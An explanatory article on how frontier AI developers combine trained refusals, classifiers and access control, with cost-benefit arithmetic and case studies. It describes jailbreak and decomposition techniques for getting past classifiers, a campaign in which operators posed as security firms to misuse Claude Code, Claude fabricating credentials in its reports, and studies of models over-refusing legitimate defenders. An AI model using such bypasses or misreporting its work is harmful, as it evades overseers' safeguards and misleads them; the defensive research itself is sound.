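# Model-level safety and access control in the deployment of frontier AI

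## Models, deployments and users: the basic terms

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, limit misuse in two ways. Model-level safety means shaping and filtering what a model says or does, whoever is using it. Access control means setting rules outside the model about who may use which model or ability, and for what purpose.

A dual-use request is harmless from one person and dangerous from another. For example, a penetration tester hired by a bank to attack its network and report the holes might ask an AI model for a working exploit, which is code that breaks into a computer through a known flaw in its software. A criminal who wants to rob the same bank might type the same words. A safeguard that works only from the words has to treat both senders alike, so it either gives the criminal the exploit or blocks the tester's legitimate request, which is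 called an over-refusal. Access control can separate the two people because it works from a record of who holds each account and what the developer allows that person to do. The developer still needs a safeguard that looks at the content, because an approved user may ask for something that nobody should have.

### Model, system and deployment

A model is a trained neural network, including its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model built into a particular application with an interface, safety filters and a setting in which people use it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines deployment as putting such a system into operational use and making it available to users.

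A developer can use one model in many systems. It might run the same weights behind a free chat website and behind a tool that it sells only to security firms. It may be right for the model to refuse a request for an exploit on the website but answer it in the tool, so nobody can judge whether the model is safe to release without specifying the deployment.

Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users reach these models through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Anyone, including a criminal, can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where the developer cannot block requests or answers.

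### Authentication, authorisation, audit and revocation

These terms come from computer security. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Butler Lampson calls authentication, authorisation and auditing the gold standard, partly as a joke, because all three begin with Au, the chemical symbol for gold.

Authentication means checking that users are who they say they are. The tester signs in with a password and a hardware key, and the developer may also have checked a passport. The developer then knows who is asking for an exploit, but not whether that person should have it, because a criminal with no record can also authenticate under a real name.

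Authorisation is the decision about what an authenticated user may do. The developer has attached a grant, or recorded permission, for exploit-writing to the tester's account but not to the criminal's. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, use "grant" as a verb meaning "authorise". The noun is more useful for AI access, because a developer can list, date and withdraw grants.

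The tester also needs the bank's consent to the attack, which no AI developer can give. On the help page for Daybreak, its access programme for security work, OpenAI tells approved users that their requests must concern systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. A developer that does not ask to see the contract is relying on the tester's claim to have permission.

An audit is a review of recorded decisions to work out what happened and why. For the exploit, the log would hold the account, the request, the time and the grant that allowed it. If the code later turns up in a real break-in, investigators can start from that record.

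Revocation takes away access that a user had. When the tester's contract with the bank ends, the developer can withdraw the grant, and the tester's next request for an exploit fails. OpenAI already revokes access on narrower grounds. Individuals who switch off the required account security can lose their Daybreak approval, though they keep their ordinary ChatGPT accounts. Revocation doesn't remove what a user has already obtained, such as an exploit that the tester saved to a laptop.

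### The access control matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes authorisation as a table. Each row stands for a subject, which is a user or program that acts (Lampson called it a "domain"). Each column stands for an object that needs protection, such as a file. The cell A(i, j) holds the set of actions that subject i may perform on object j. When subject d tries to read file n, the file-handling program looks for "read" in A(d, n) and refuses the request if it is missing.

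In an AI service the objects can be capabilities. A small matrix for three users might look like this, with a dash for an empty cell:

| | Explain a published software flaw | Write a working exploit | Discuss dangerous pathogens in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | use | – | – |
| Penetration tester | use | use | – |
| Vaccine researcher | use | – | use |

The criminal, with an ordinary account, is in the top row. The tester and the vaccine researcher, in the other two rows, may have passed equally strict checks, and neither has a higher level of access, because each holds a permission that the other lacks. This follows the rule of least privilege, under which every user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Lampson also gave each permission a "copy flag", which determines whether its holder may pass it on. If the flag is off, the tester can ask for exploits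 but cannot pass that permission to a colleague.

All this depends on identifying the correct row. In one of Lampson's idealised systems, the system starts every message with a number that identifies the sender. If process 6389 sends 31, 45, 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9, and the sender cannot change the first number. When a user types "I am a penetration tester" into a prompt, that claim is part of the message content, like 31, 45, 9, rather than an identifier supplied by the system.

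Assigning a request to a column is harder for an AI service than for a file system. A request to read a file includes the file's name, but exploit-writing has no label in a model's weights and is not separate from ordinary programming there, so the service first has to work out that a request belongs in that column. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes a scheme in which the system detects the category of a request, checks whether the user has the right verification, and then either answers or asks the user to complete it. This scheme combines the two kinds of safeguard in one mechanism, using the login to pick the row and a judgement about content to pick the column.

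### Safeguards from the weights outward

Safety training is the innermost safeguard. Developers train the model further on examples of good behaviour, including refusals, or reward it for the answers that people prefer. This training changes the weights, so its effect is present in every deployment that uses them, and the model may decline to write the exploit no matter who asks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak does this for a whole class of harmful tasks.

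Content classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model, that read requests and outputs and block those in a forbidden category. Some services use a fallback instead, sending the flagged request to a less capable model.

A developer may control access by identity, sorting its users into tiers, each with its own entry requirements and permitted tasks. Trusted access programmes, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic now run, give verified users a model with some safeguards reduced.

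Monitoring after the fact is the outermost layer. Staff and automated tools search the logs for patterns that nobody could see in a single exchange. Somebody who splits the exploit into twenty innocent-looking questions may get each one past a classifier, but all twenty are in the same account's history. (Spreading them over several accounts makes the pattern harder to find, which is one reason to verify identities.)

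This order starts at the weights and moves outward. It is not chronological, since users log in before they type anything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) instead arranges safeguards by stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse once outsiders use the model.

Usage varies, mostly over how to categorise classifiers. OpenAI tells Daybreak users that they may still meet "system-level safety messages", which block, slow or reroute a request, and "model-level refusals", in which the model responds but declines to help. These labels accurately describe where the software runs, but location is a poor guide to what a safeguard can do. It can also be hard to say whether a classifier is inside or outside the model, since some classifiers, known as linear probes, use the model's own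 internal activations. The evidence a safeguard uses matters more to the tester and the criminal. Content classifiers and trained refusals both assess content, so both count as model-level safety below. If a developer relaxes a classifier for accounts with a particular grant, that change is access control, but the classifier still assesses content.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the field more finely:

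| Category | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Keep dangerous knowledge or skills out of the model | Filtering training data, "unlearning" after training |
| Behavioural alignment | Train the model to refuse and to behave well on its own | Fine-tuning on refusals, learning from human feedback |
| Detection and intervention | Spot worrying use and respond to it | Classifiers, probes, human review, log analysis |
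| Access control | Govern who uses the model, which capabilities they get and what the model can touch | User verification, tiers, staged deployment, sandboxing |
| Supporting ecosystem | Help others to defend themselves | Sharing threat information, early warning systems |

Capability limitation is a model-level measure, so it affects every user. A model that never learned to write exploits cannot write one for the bank's tester either. The Forum warns that removing all dual-use material from the training data would badly damage a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Its access control category covers the model's permissions as well as rules about users, such as whether an AI agent may run code or reach the network without a human's approval.

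### From staged release to structured access

The distinction grew out of an argument about publishing. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released a much smaller version instead (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). In May it adopted "staged release", publishing larger versions gradually so that it had time to study each one. The public got a model with 345 million parameters, while selected partners worked with the larger ones. OpenAI released the full model in November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though outside partners had found that extremist groups could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI could not have recalled the published copies if they had. When OpenAI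 launched GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the model on its own servers. It approved customers, reviewed their applications before launch and could cut them off for spam or harassment. OpenAI (2020) said it wanted the revenue, but also argued that with an open-source release, "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named this arrangement "structured access" and defined it as a controlled interaction that prevents harmful use and stops users from escaping the controls by modifying or copying the system. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. GPT-2's release did not qualify, because OpenAI chose which files to disclose but had no control over them afterwards. Shevlane also separated "software-level" controls, which are in the AI system, from "procedural" controls, which govern how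 users reach it. For example, a developer that does not want its model diagnosing patients can remove medicine from the training data, or it can vet customers and turn away those who want diagnoses. In response to the complaint that structured access centralises power in AI companies, Shevlane suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, though how well this answers the complaint depends on the rules they set. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) disputes the idea that developers can build safety into the model alone. Its main example is phishing emails, which are ordinary emails with a link to a malicious page. The model has no access to that page, so the only way to make it refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails.

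Narayanan and Kapoor still accept in the essay that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is wrong whoever asks for it, and that models should refuse to make it. They do not rely mainly on access control either, and want defences where attacks land, such as email scanners and lists of malicious addresses. They see the main advantage of closed models as letting developers search past queries for misuse. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. A footnote to the original essay offers a workable way to sort them, which is to consider how much would be lost if the model refused everyone. A model cannot determine whether the person depicted in a requested nude image consented, yet many developers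 refuse all such requests because little is lost by doing so, whereas a great deal would be lost by refusing to write any emails. By that test the exploit is a poor candidate for a blanket refusal, since penetration testers need exploits for their work.

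## Why the words of a request cannot show who is asking

A developer that does not want to refuse exploits to everyone has to identify the people who should get them, and the request itself is poor evidence of who they are. The model has only the text the user supplies, and a malicious user can supply the same text as a legitimate one with almost no effort. So for dual-use requests, no policy based on content alone can serve legitimate users and also stop malicious ones.

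*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Evžen Wybitul, ETH Zurich, 2025) makes this argument with a question from virology: "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine designer needs the answer because a vaccine has to train the immune system on those features. Someone who wants to alter a virus to evade existing immunity needs the same answer. Making the model harder to jailbreak does not help, because both people have asked a normal biology question without tricking the model.

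The argument does not cover every dangerous request. In its account of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, Anthropic lists some activities, such as writing ransomware, that it blocks for everyone because they help attackers far more than defenders. It lists exploit development and penetration testing separately, as "high-risk dual use", and writes that the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It expects to block these activities too, even for a bank's penetration tester, until it can better limit them to people it knows to be acting in good faith.

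### Claims about identity

Asking users to explain who they are does not solve the problem, because the explanation is only more text. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) falsely told five AI models that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the bare claim. Abbas and Xu then asked each model to test the claim with its own questions. Claude declined because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote some questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama each set a quiz, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the answers came from public documentation and plausible engineering detail. Accepting the claim gave the user no new powers in these tests. One staged conversation per model cannot give a failure rate, but it shows how a model can go from "I cannot verify this" to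 "verified" without any evidence from outside the chat.

A model that distrusts such claims can refuse legitimate users. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 prompts, all from legitimate defenders in a US student competition where teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The three models they tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. They refused 21.8% of those that mentioned authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), against 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the authorisation wording, refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the gap probably did not arise only because students explained themselves more when a task sounded worse. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate these claims with jailbreaks, where attackers often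 use them.

Newer models may treat the students better. However, a model that believed the students would also have to believe anyone who copied their sentences.

*SudoBench* (2026) tests AI agents on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not, that look identical to the model unless the surrounding software supplies the authorisation context. Without that context, models refused 40% of the unauthorised requests and completed a little over 60% of the authorised ones. The share of unauthorised requests that were not refused was therefore close to the completion rate for authorised ones, as one would expect if the models could not tell them apart. With the context, refusals of unauthorised requests rose to 86%, but completion of authorised requests hardly changed, staying between 61.0% and 63.2%, partly because models misread the list of permissions and reported that an authorisation was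 missing.

### The decision in numbers

Suppose 10,000 people send the same dual-use request, and 100 of them are malicious. Each answer to a legitimate user does 1 unit of good, and each malicious user who succeeds does 1,000 units of harm. These figures are invented to show what the decision to answer depends on.

With 99 legitimate users for each malicious one, answering everyone does more good than harm only if one malicious success does less than 99 times as much harm as one legitimate answer does good. If it does 1,000 times as much, answering 10,000 users does 9,900 units of good and 100,000 units of harm, so the developer does better to refuse them all.

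A content filter cannot improve on this, because the two groups send the same words. Any rule that lets through half of the legitimate requests will, on average, let through half of the malicious ones. Such a rule halves the loss but does not turn it into a gain, and the threshold stays at 99.

Suppose the developer checks users by some means outside the conversation, and the check passes 80% of legitimate users and 1% of malicious ones. The model then answers 7,920 legitimate users and one malicious user. The threshold rises to 7,920, which is above 1,000, so answering verified users is worthwhile. If the check instead passes 20% of malicious users, the model answers 20 of them. The threshold falls to 396, and refusing everyone is again the better choice.

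| Policy | Legitimate users answered | Malicious users answered | Net units of good | Answering pays if the harm ratio is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 9,900 | 100 | −90,100 | 99 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Verify, passing 1% of malicious users | 7,920 | 1 | +6,920 | 7,920 |
| Verify, passing 20% of malicious users | 7,920 | 20 | −12,080 | 396 |

The break-even false-acceptance rate is about 7.9%, since 7,920 units of good offset 7.92 malicious successes out of a possible 100. More generally, the threshold ratio of harm per malicious success to good per legitimate success equals the number of legitimate askers per malicious asker, multiplied by the legitimate pass rate divided by the malicious pass rate. In this example, verification must pass legitimate users at just over ten times the rate of malicious ones. A check that deters both groups equally does not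 raise the threshold, however strict it feels.

The answer depends on the inputs. If only one asker in 10,000 is malicious, the threshold for answering everyone is 9,999 and the developer should not bother with verification. The harm figure should also count only what the attacker could not have got elsewhere. Anthropic reasons this way about searching for software flaws. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, and is much less worried about flaws those models can already find. Even the good version of verification turns away 1,980 legitimate users, who may be students, freelancers or people in countries whose certificates the developer does not recognise.

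Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but accepted that because misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, mainly on everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Better classification of content had unblocked the questions that were never very dangerous, but for the dual-use ones Anthropic said it was working on access for trusted users.

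How much trouble verification would cause legitimate users depends on what the developer does now. If the developer already refuses a request, offering verification leaves these users no worse off, because they can decline it. If the developer currently answers the request, verification is a new obstacle. Wybitul estimated that 0.85% of queries would face this obstacle under a deliberately crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens. For comparison, the paper reports that one of Anthropic's existing classifier systems wrongly refused harmless queries at a rate of around 0.5%.

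The estimate is rough. It comes from a dataset of one million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude, which Anthropic had sorted by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose names contained strings such as "virus", "microb" and "infect". The list also included "cell" and "neuro", so it caught much biology unrelated to pathogens, which inflates the figure. But the dataset left out business customers, such as drug companies, who presumably ask about pathogens more often. The estimate is also an average over all users, and the effect would vary widely between them. Most people would never notice the system, while a virologist might run into it several times an hour until the verification came through.

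### Splitting a task into innocent questions

In a decomposition attack, a user splits a forbidden task into several questions that each look innocent, then combines the answers. A model would probably refuse to explain how to modify a virus so that it avoids the immune system, but it might well answer a series of smaller questions about how immunity works, including one about surface proteins. Unlike in an ordinary jailbreak, the model never gives a forbidden answer, so a safeguard could judge every question correctly and still fail to prevent the harm.

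*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that attackers got better results as they split a task into more parts, but that splitting worked less well than asking directly when the model was willing to answer. Splitting is therefore useful to an attacker mainly when the model would refuse the direct request.

Attackers combined decomposition with a false identity in an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. Their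 software broke each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave these to separate instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the instance doing it did not have the wider context.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as going from reconnaissance to a break-in. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

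A genuine penetration test would have involved much of the same activity, and the group relied mostly on open-source tools built for penetration testers. The important difference was that the targets had not agreed to be tested, and reading the prompts could not establish that. The operation's sustained activity eventually exposed it, and Anthropic then spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts. Requiring proof of employment at a security firm would have made the lie harder to tell, but it is much less clear that this would have stopped a state intelligence service.

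### Evidence from longer conversations and account history

One objection is that a safeguard can judge many requests together. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), which still described requiring authorisation for dual-use capabilities as hypothetical, suggested training classifiers to separate legitimate from malicious intent. A single question about surface proteins would give such a classifier little evidence of intent, but fifty messages might reveal a plan.

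Sometimes they do. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, some of them containing decomposition attacks. Monitors that read the transcripts and judged the agent's actions did well at telling harmful ones from harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.95. (AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

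The monitors did much worse on timing. Pramod and colleagues counted a detection as timely only if it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack, and every monitor they tried did poorly by this measure on decomposition attacks. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm before message 14 would interrupt work that still looks innocent, and an alarm after message 68 would be too late to stop the data from leaking.

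The benchmark's harmful transcripts also end with the agent doing something recognisably harmful. This is realistic for a phishing operation but less so for biology, where an attacker can collect the answers and do the dangerous part in a laboratory, leaving a conversation that reads like anyone else's research.

A monitor that is unsure of a user's intent could ask what the information is for. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) trains a monitor that can probe intent as one of several options short of refusal. But the monitor has to infer intent from the conversation alone, so a good liar can prepare an answer. The paper also notes that intervening too aggressively causes over-refusal.

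Account history is better evidence than the words of a request because it records behaviour over time and is harder to fake. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. But a developer can build up this history only by answering requests, and an attacker can start again with a new account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the operator of a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve was back within days of being banned.

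*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious the problem of new accounts is, even for an ideal defender that knows exactly what each request would contribute to a forbidden task and remembers every earlier request. Suppose three accounts each ask for one harmless piece of the task. They might belong to a single attacker, who combines the answers, or to three strangers. The service's records are the same in both cases, so the defender must make the same decisions, even though only the first case leads to harm.

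Sun and colleagues found that a defender can still do well against an attacker who gets one attempt if legitimate users keep stable, recognisable accounts, since the attacker's new accounts then stand out. That advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn from what the service blocks. In the paper's experiments, all ten defences either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many ordinary requests. The paper's suggested remedies include linking accounts reliably to their owners and making new identities costly.

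### Partial answers

The developer could instead give everyone a weaker answer, such as a general explanation without the working details. If this answer does half the good and half the harm of a full one, the threshold is still 99. If it does half the good but only a fiftieth of the harm, the threshold rises to 2,475, and giving it to all 10,000 people does more good than harm. So partial answers work when most legitimate users can do without the dangerous detail, as a student asking why flu vaccines need updating can do without a lab protocol.

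Professionals often need the same detail that makes an answer dangerous. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a biology request, the request goes to the less capable Opus 5 instead. Anthropic says that because of this Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The weaker model's answers can also be dangerous. In a case Anthropic described in September 2026, a user who reached Opus 5 through an unauthorised reseller had it draft a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design, in about an hour. The project concerned the genes that orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, use to disable the immune system. The classifiers let it through because its stated aim was to weaken the virus by deleting one such gene. Anthropic points out that knowing what these genes do is equally useful to somebody who wants to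 preserve or strengthen them.

### Identity and purpose

The most serious objection to verification is that a developer can know who somebody is without knowing what they intend. The orthopoxvirus application was one of five biology cases in that report, all involving working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It concluded that a classifier cannot both enable the benefits and prevent the harm in such technical areas, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. But many of these scientists could presumably have proved their names, degrees and employers easily.

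The person making a request might not even know the purpose of the work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A Biopreparat scientist could have passed an identity check and honestly described the research as peaceful. A check on names and qualifications would pass dangerous users from such a programme about as often as safe users, so in the calculation above it would be no more useful than reading the request.

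Verification, unlike the text of a request, ties the request to a person whom the developer can investigate, refuse to readmit or report, which should deter some people who would lie to a chatbot. It can also check who funds and oversees a laboratory. Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), wants only trusted researchers to have models this capable, so that scientists in Russia, China and North Korea cannot use them for weapons programmes. A rule like that doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions, but it is blunt. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

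## Safeguards that judge content: trained refusals and classifiers

Developers can verify who holds an account, but they still need safety training and content classifiers to judge what that person asks for and what the model answers.

### How training produces refusals and partial answers

Safety training starts from a written policy on what the model may help with. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to follow such a policy.

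OpenAI began with supervised training. It took safety-related prompts, attached the relevant policy to each with an instruction to consult it, and recorded an existing model's reasoning and answers. Another model filtered out the unsafe answers. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the new model to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it would apply the policy without having it in the prompt.

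These examples teach the model to choose between three responses. It answers harmless questions in full. If a full answer would be dangerous but a general one would not, it gives a "safe completion", which is high-level guidance without the operational detail. If even general guidance would do harm, the model declines, briefly explains why and suggests something it can do instead.

Reinforcement learning then refines the behaviour. The model writes answers, other models score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is r = h × s. An answer can score as helpful indirectly, for example by suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

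Suppose somebody asks for a working exploit. With invented scores, the exploit itself might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of the flaw and how to patch it might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it over the other two. But a fully helpful answer that breaks the policy slightly, with h = 1 and s = 0.7, would earn 0.7, more than the explanation, so multiplying the scores doesn't rule out violations. How strictly the model follows the policy therefore depends on how harshly the safety scorer marks borderline answers.

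OpenAI previously trained its models either to comply or to refuse depending on the user's apparent intent, which made the models sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which o3, an older OpenAI model, worked out the figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same figures. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the prompt was worded neutrally, and offered to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer.

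OpenAI changed its policy along with the training. The old test was whether the prompt sought advice on wrongdoing, and the new one is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. GPT-5 may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves work. It should still refuse anyone who openly states that they intend harm, even if the information is otherwise allowed.

To measure the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in the safety method and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers also scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2.

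Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers and 87% of the refusal-trained answers as safe. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%.

The failures also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This comparison is less controlled, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in more than their safety training. OpenAI has kept the approach, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a separate heading for safe completions by agents.

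*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests how well models adjust their help to the user's intent. It keeps the task roughly fixed and varies the request between benign, dual-use and malicious versions. A model that does well on it should be more useful to honest people, but a malicious user can choose the benign wording, so the safety of a partial answer still depends on what it contains.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, whereas safety training teaches the model to withhold it. Typically, the developer collects some text for the model to forget, such as protocols for enhancing viruses, and some for it to retain, such as general biology. Further training then makes the model worse at predicting or using the dangerous text while keeping its performance on the other text steady.

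If harmful knowledge could be completely removed from a model, a jailbreak could not extract it. Removal would also protect open-weight models, whose users can leave out any classifier. But it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped producing it, in which case a little further training may bring it back. Harmful knowledge also overlaps with useful knowledge, so a model that can no longer write exploits may be worse at fixing the flaws they use.

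### Building a classifier from written rules

A classifier runs separately from the model, so a prompt that gets past the model's trained refusals does not disable the classifier. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic made this point in June 2026 in response to a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5.

Anthropic calls its version a constitutional classifier, after the "constitution", a list of rules for what to allow and what to block. Developers use the rules to generate artificial conversations, some acceptable and some not, and train a small language model to tell them apart. They then choose a threshold, the score above which the system blocks a conversation. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026)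 calibrated several classifiers to block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges.

Anthropic's 2025 design had an input classifier that read the prompt and an output classifier that read only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found two ways around it. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking code file and have the model reassemble them. An attacker could also ask for the answer in riddles or code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, which look innocent without the question. Such tricks can also make the model perform worse. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

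The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it that reads all traffic and passes about 10% on to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable from the cheaper classifier because they only trigger a closer look.

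The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As the protected model writes each token, or piece of a word, the probe multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model has to compute those activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example with Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

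Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score an unfinished one. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over 16 tokens and give most weight to the places where the scores are highest. The probe can then give the opening a low score without penalty and a high score once the harmful part begins.

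In production, about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the two scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The researchers paid people to attack each design and try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an undefended model's answer.

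| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. At the old design's vulnerability rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final design may well be the most robust of the four, but finding only one vulnerability in it is not enough to establish that.

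No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two classifiers in sequence either, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about what the best attackers can do.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The original 2025 classifiers refused 0.38% and added 23% to the cost of running the model. Both sets of rules covered only weapons that can cause mass casualties, which few people ask about.

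### Claude Fable 5 and its four categories of cyber use

Fable 5 needed much broader rules. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's outputs to train a competing model). At launch, flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and the user got a notice. Mythos 5, released to selected partners on the same day, is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

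For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware, theft of data | Block for everyone |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, gaining higher privileges on a system, finding flaws that other available models would miss | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
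| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The bank's penetration tester falls in the high-risk row, where the decision depends, in Anthropic's words, on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", but the classifier has no evidence of either.

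Anthropic admits that some prohibited activities also have regular defensive uses. For example, defenders practise evading antivirus software to test their own protection. The line between prohibited and high-risk use is therefore a matter of judgement, and Anthropic says it may add items to the prohibited list or remove them.

Fable 5's classifier blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably benign. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. A harmful request that looks somewhat safer than it is will probably still fall within the margin, so the classifier misses fewer harmful requests. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected it to frustrate users.

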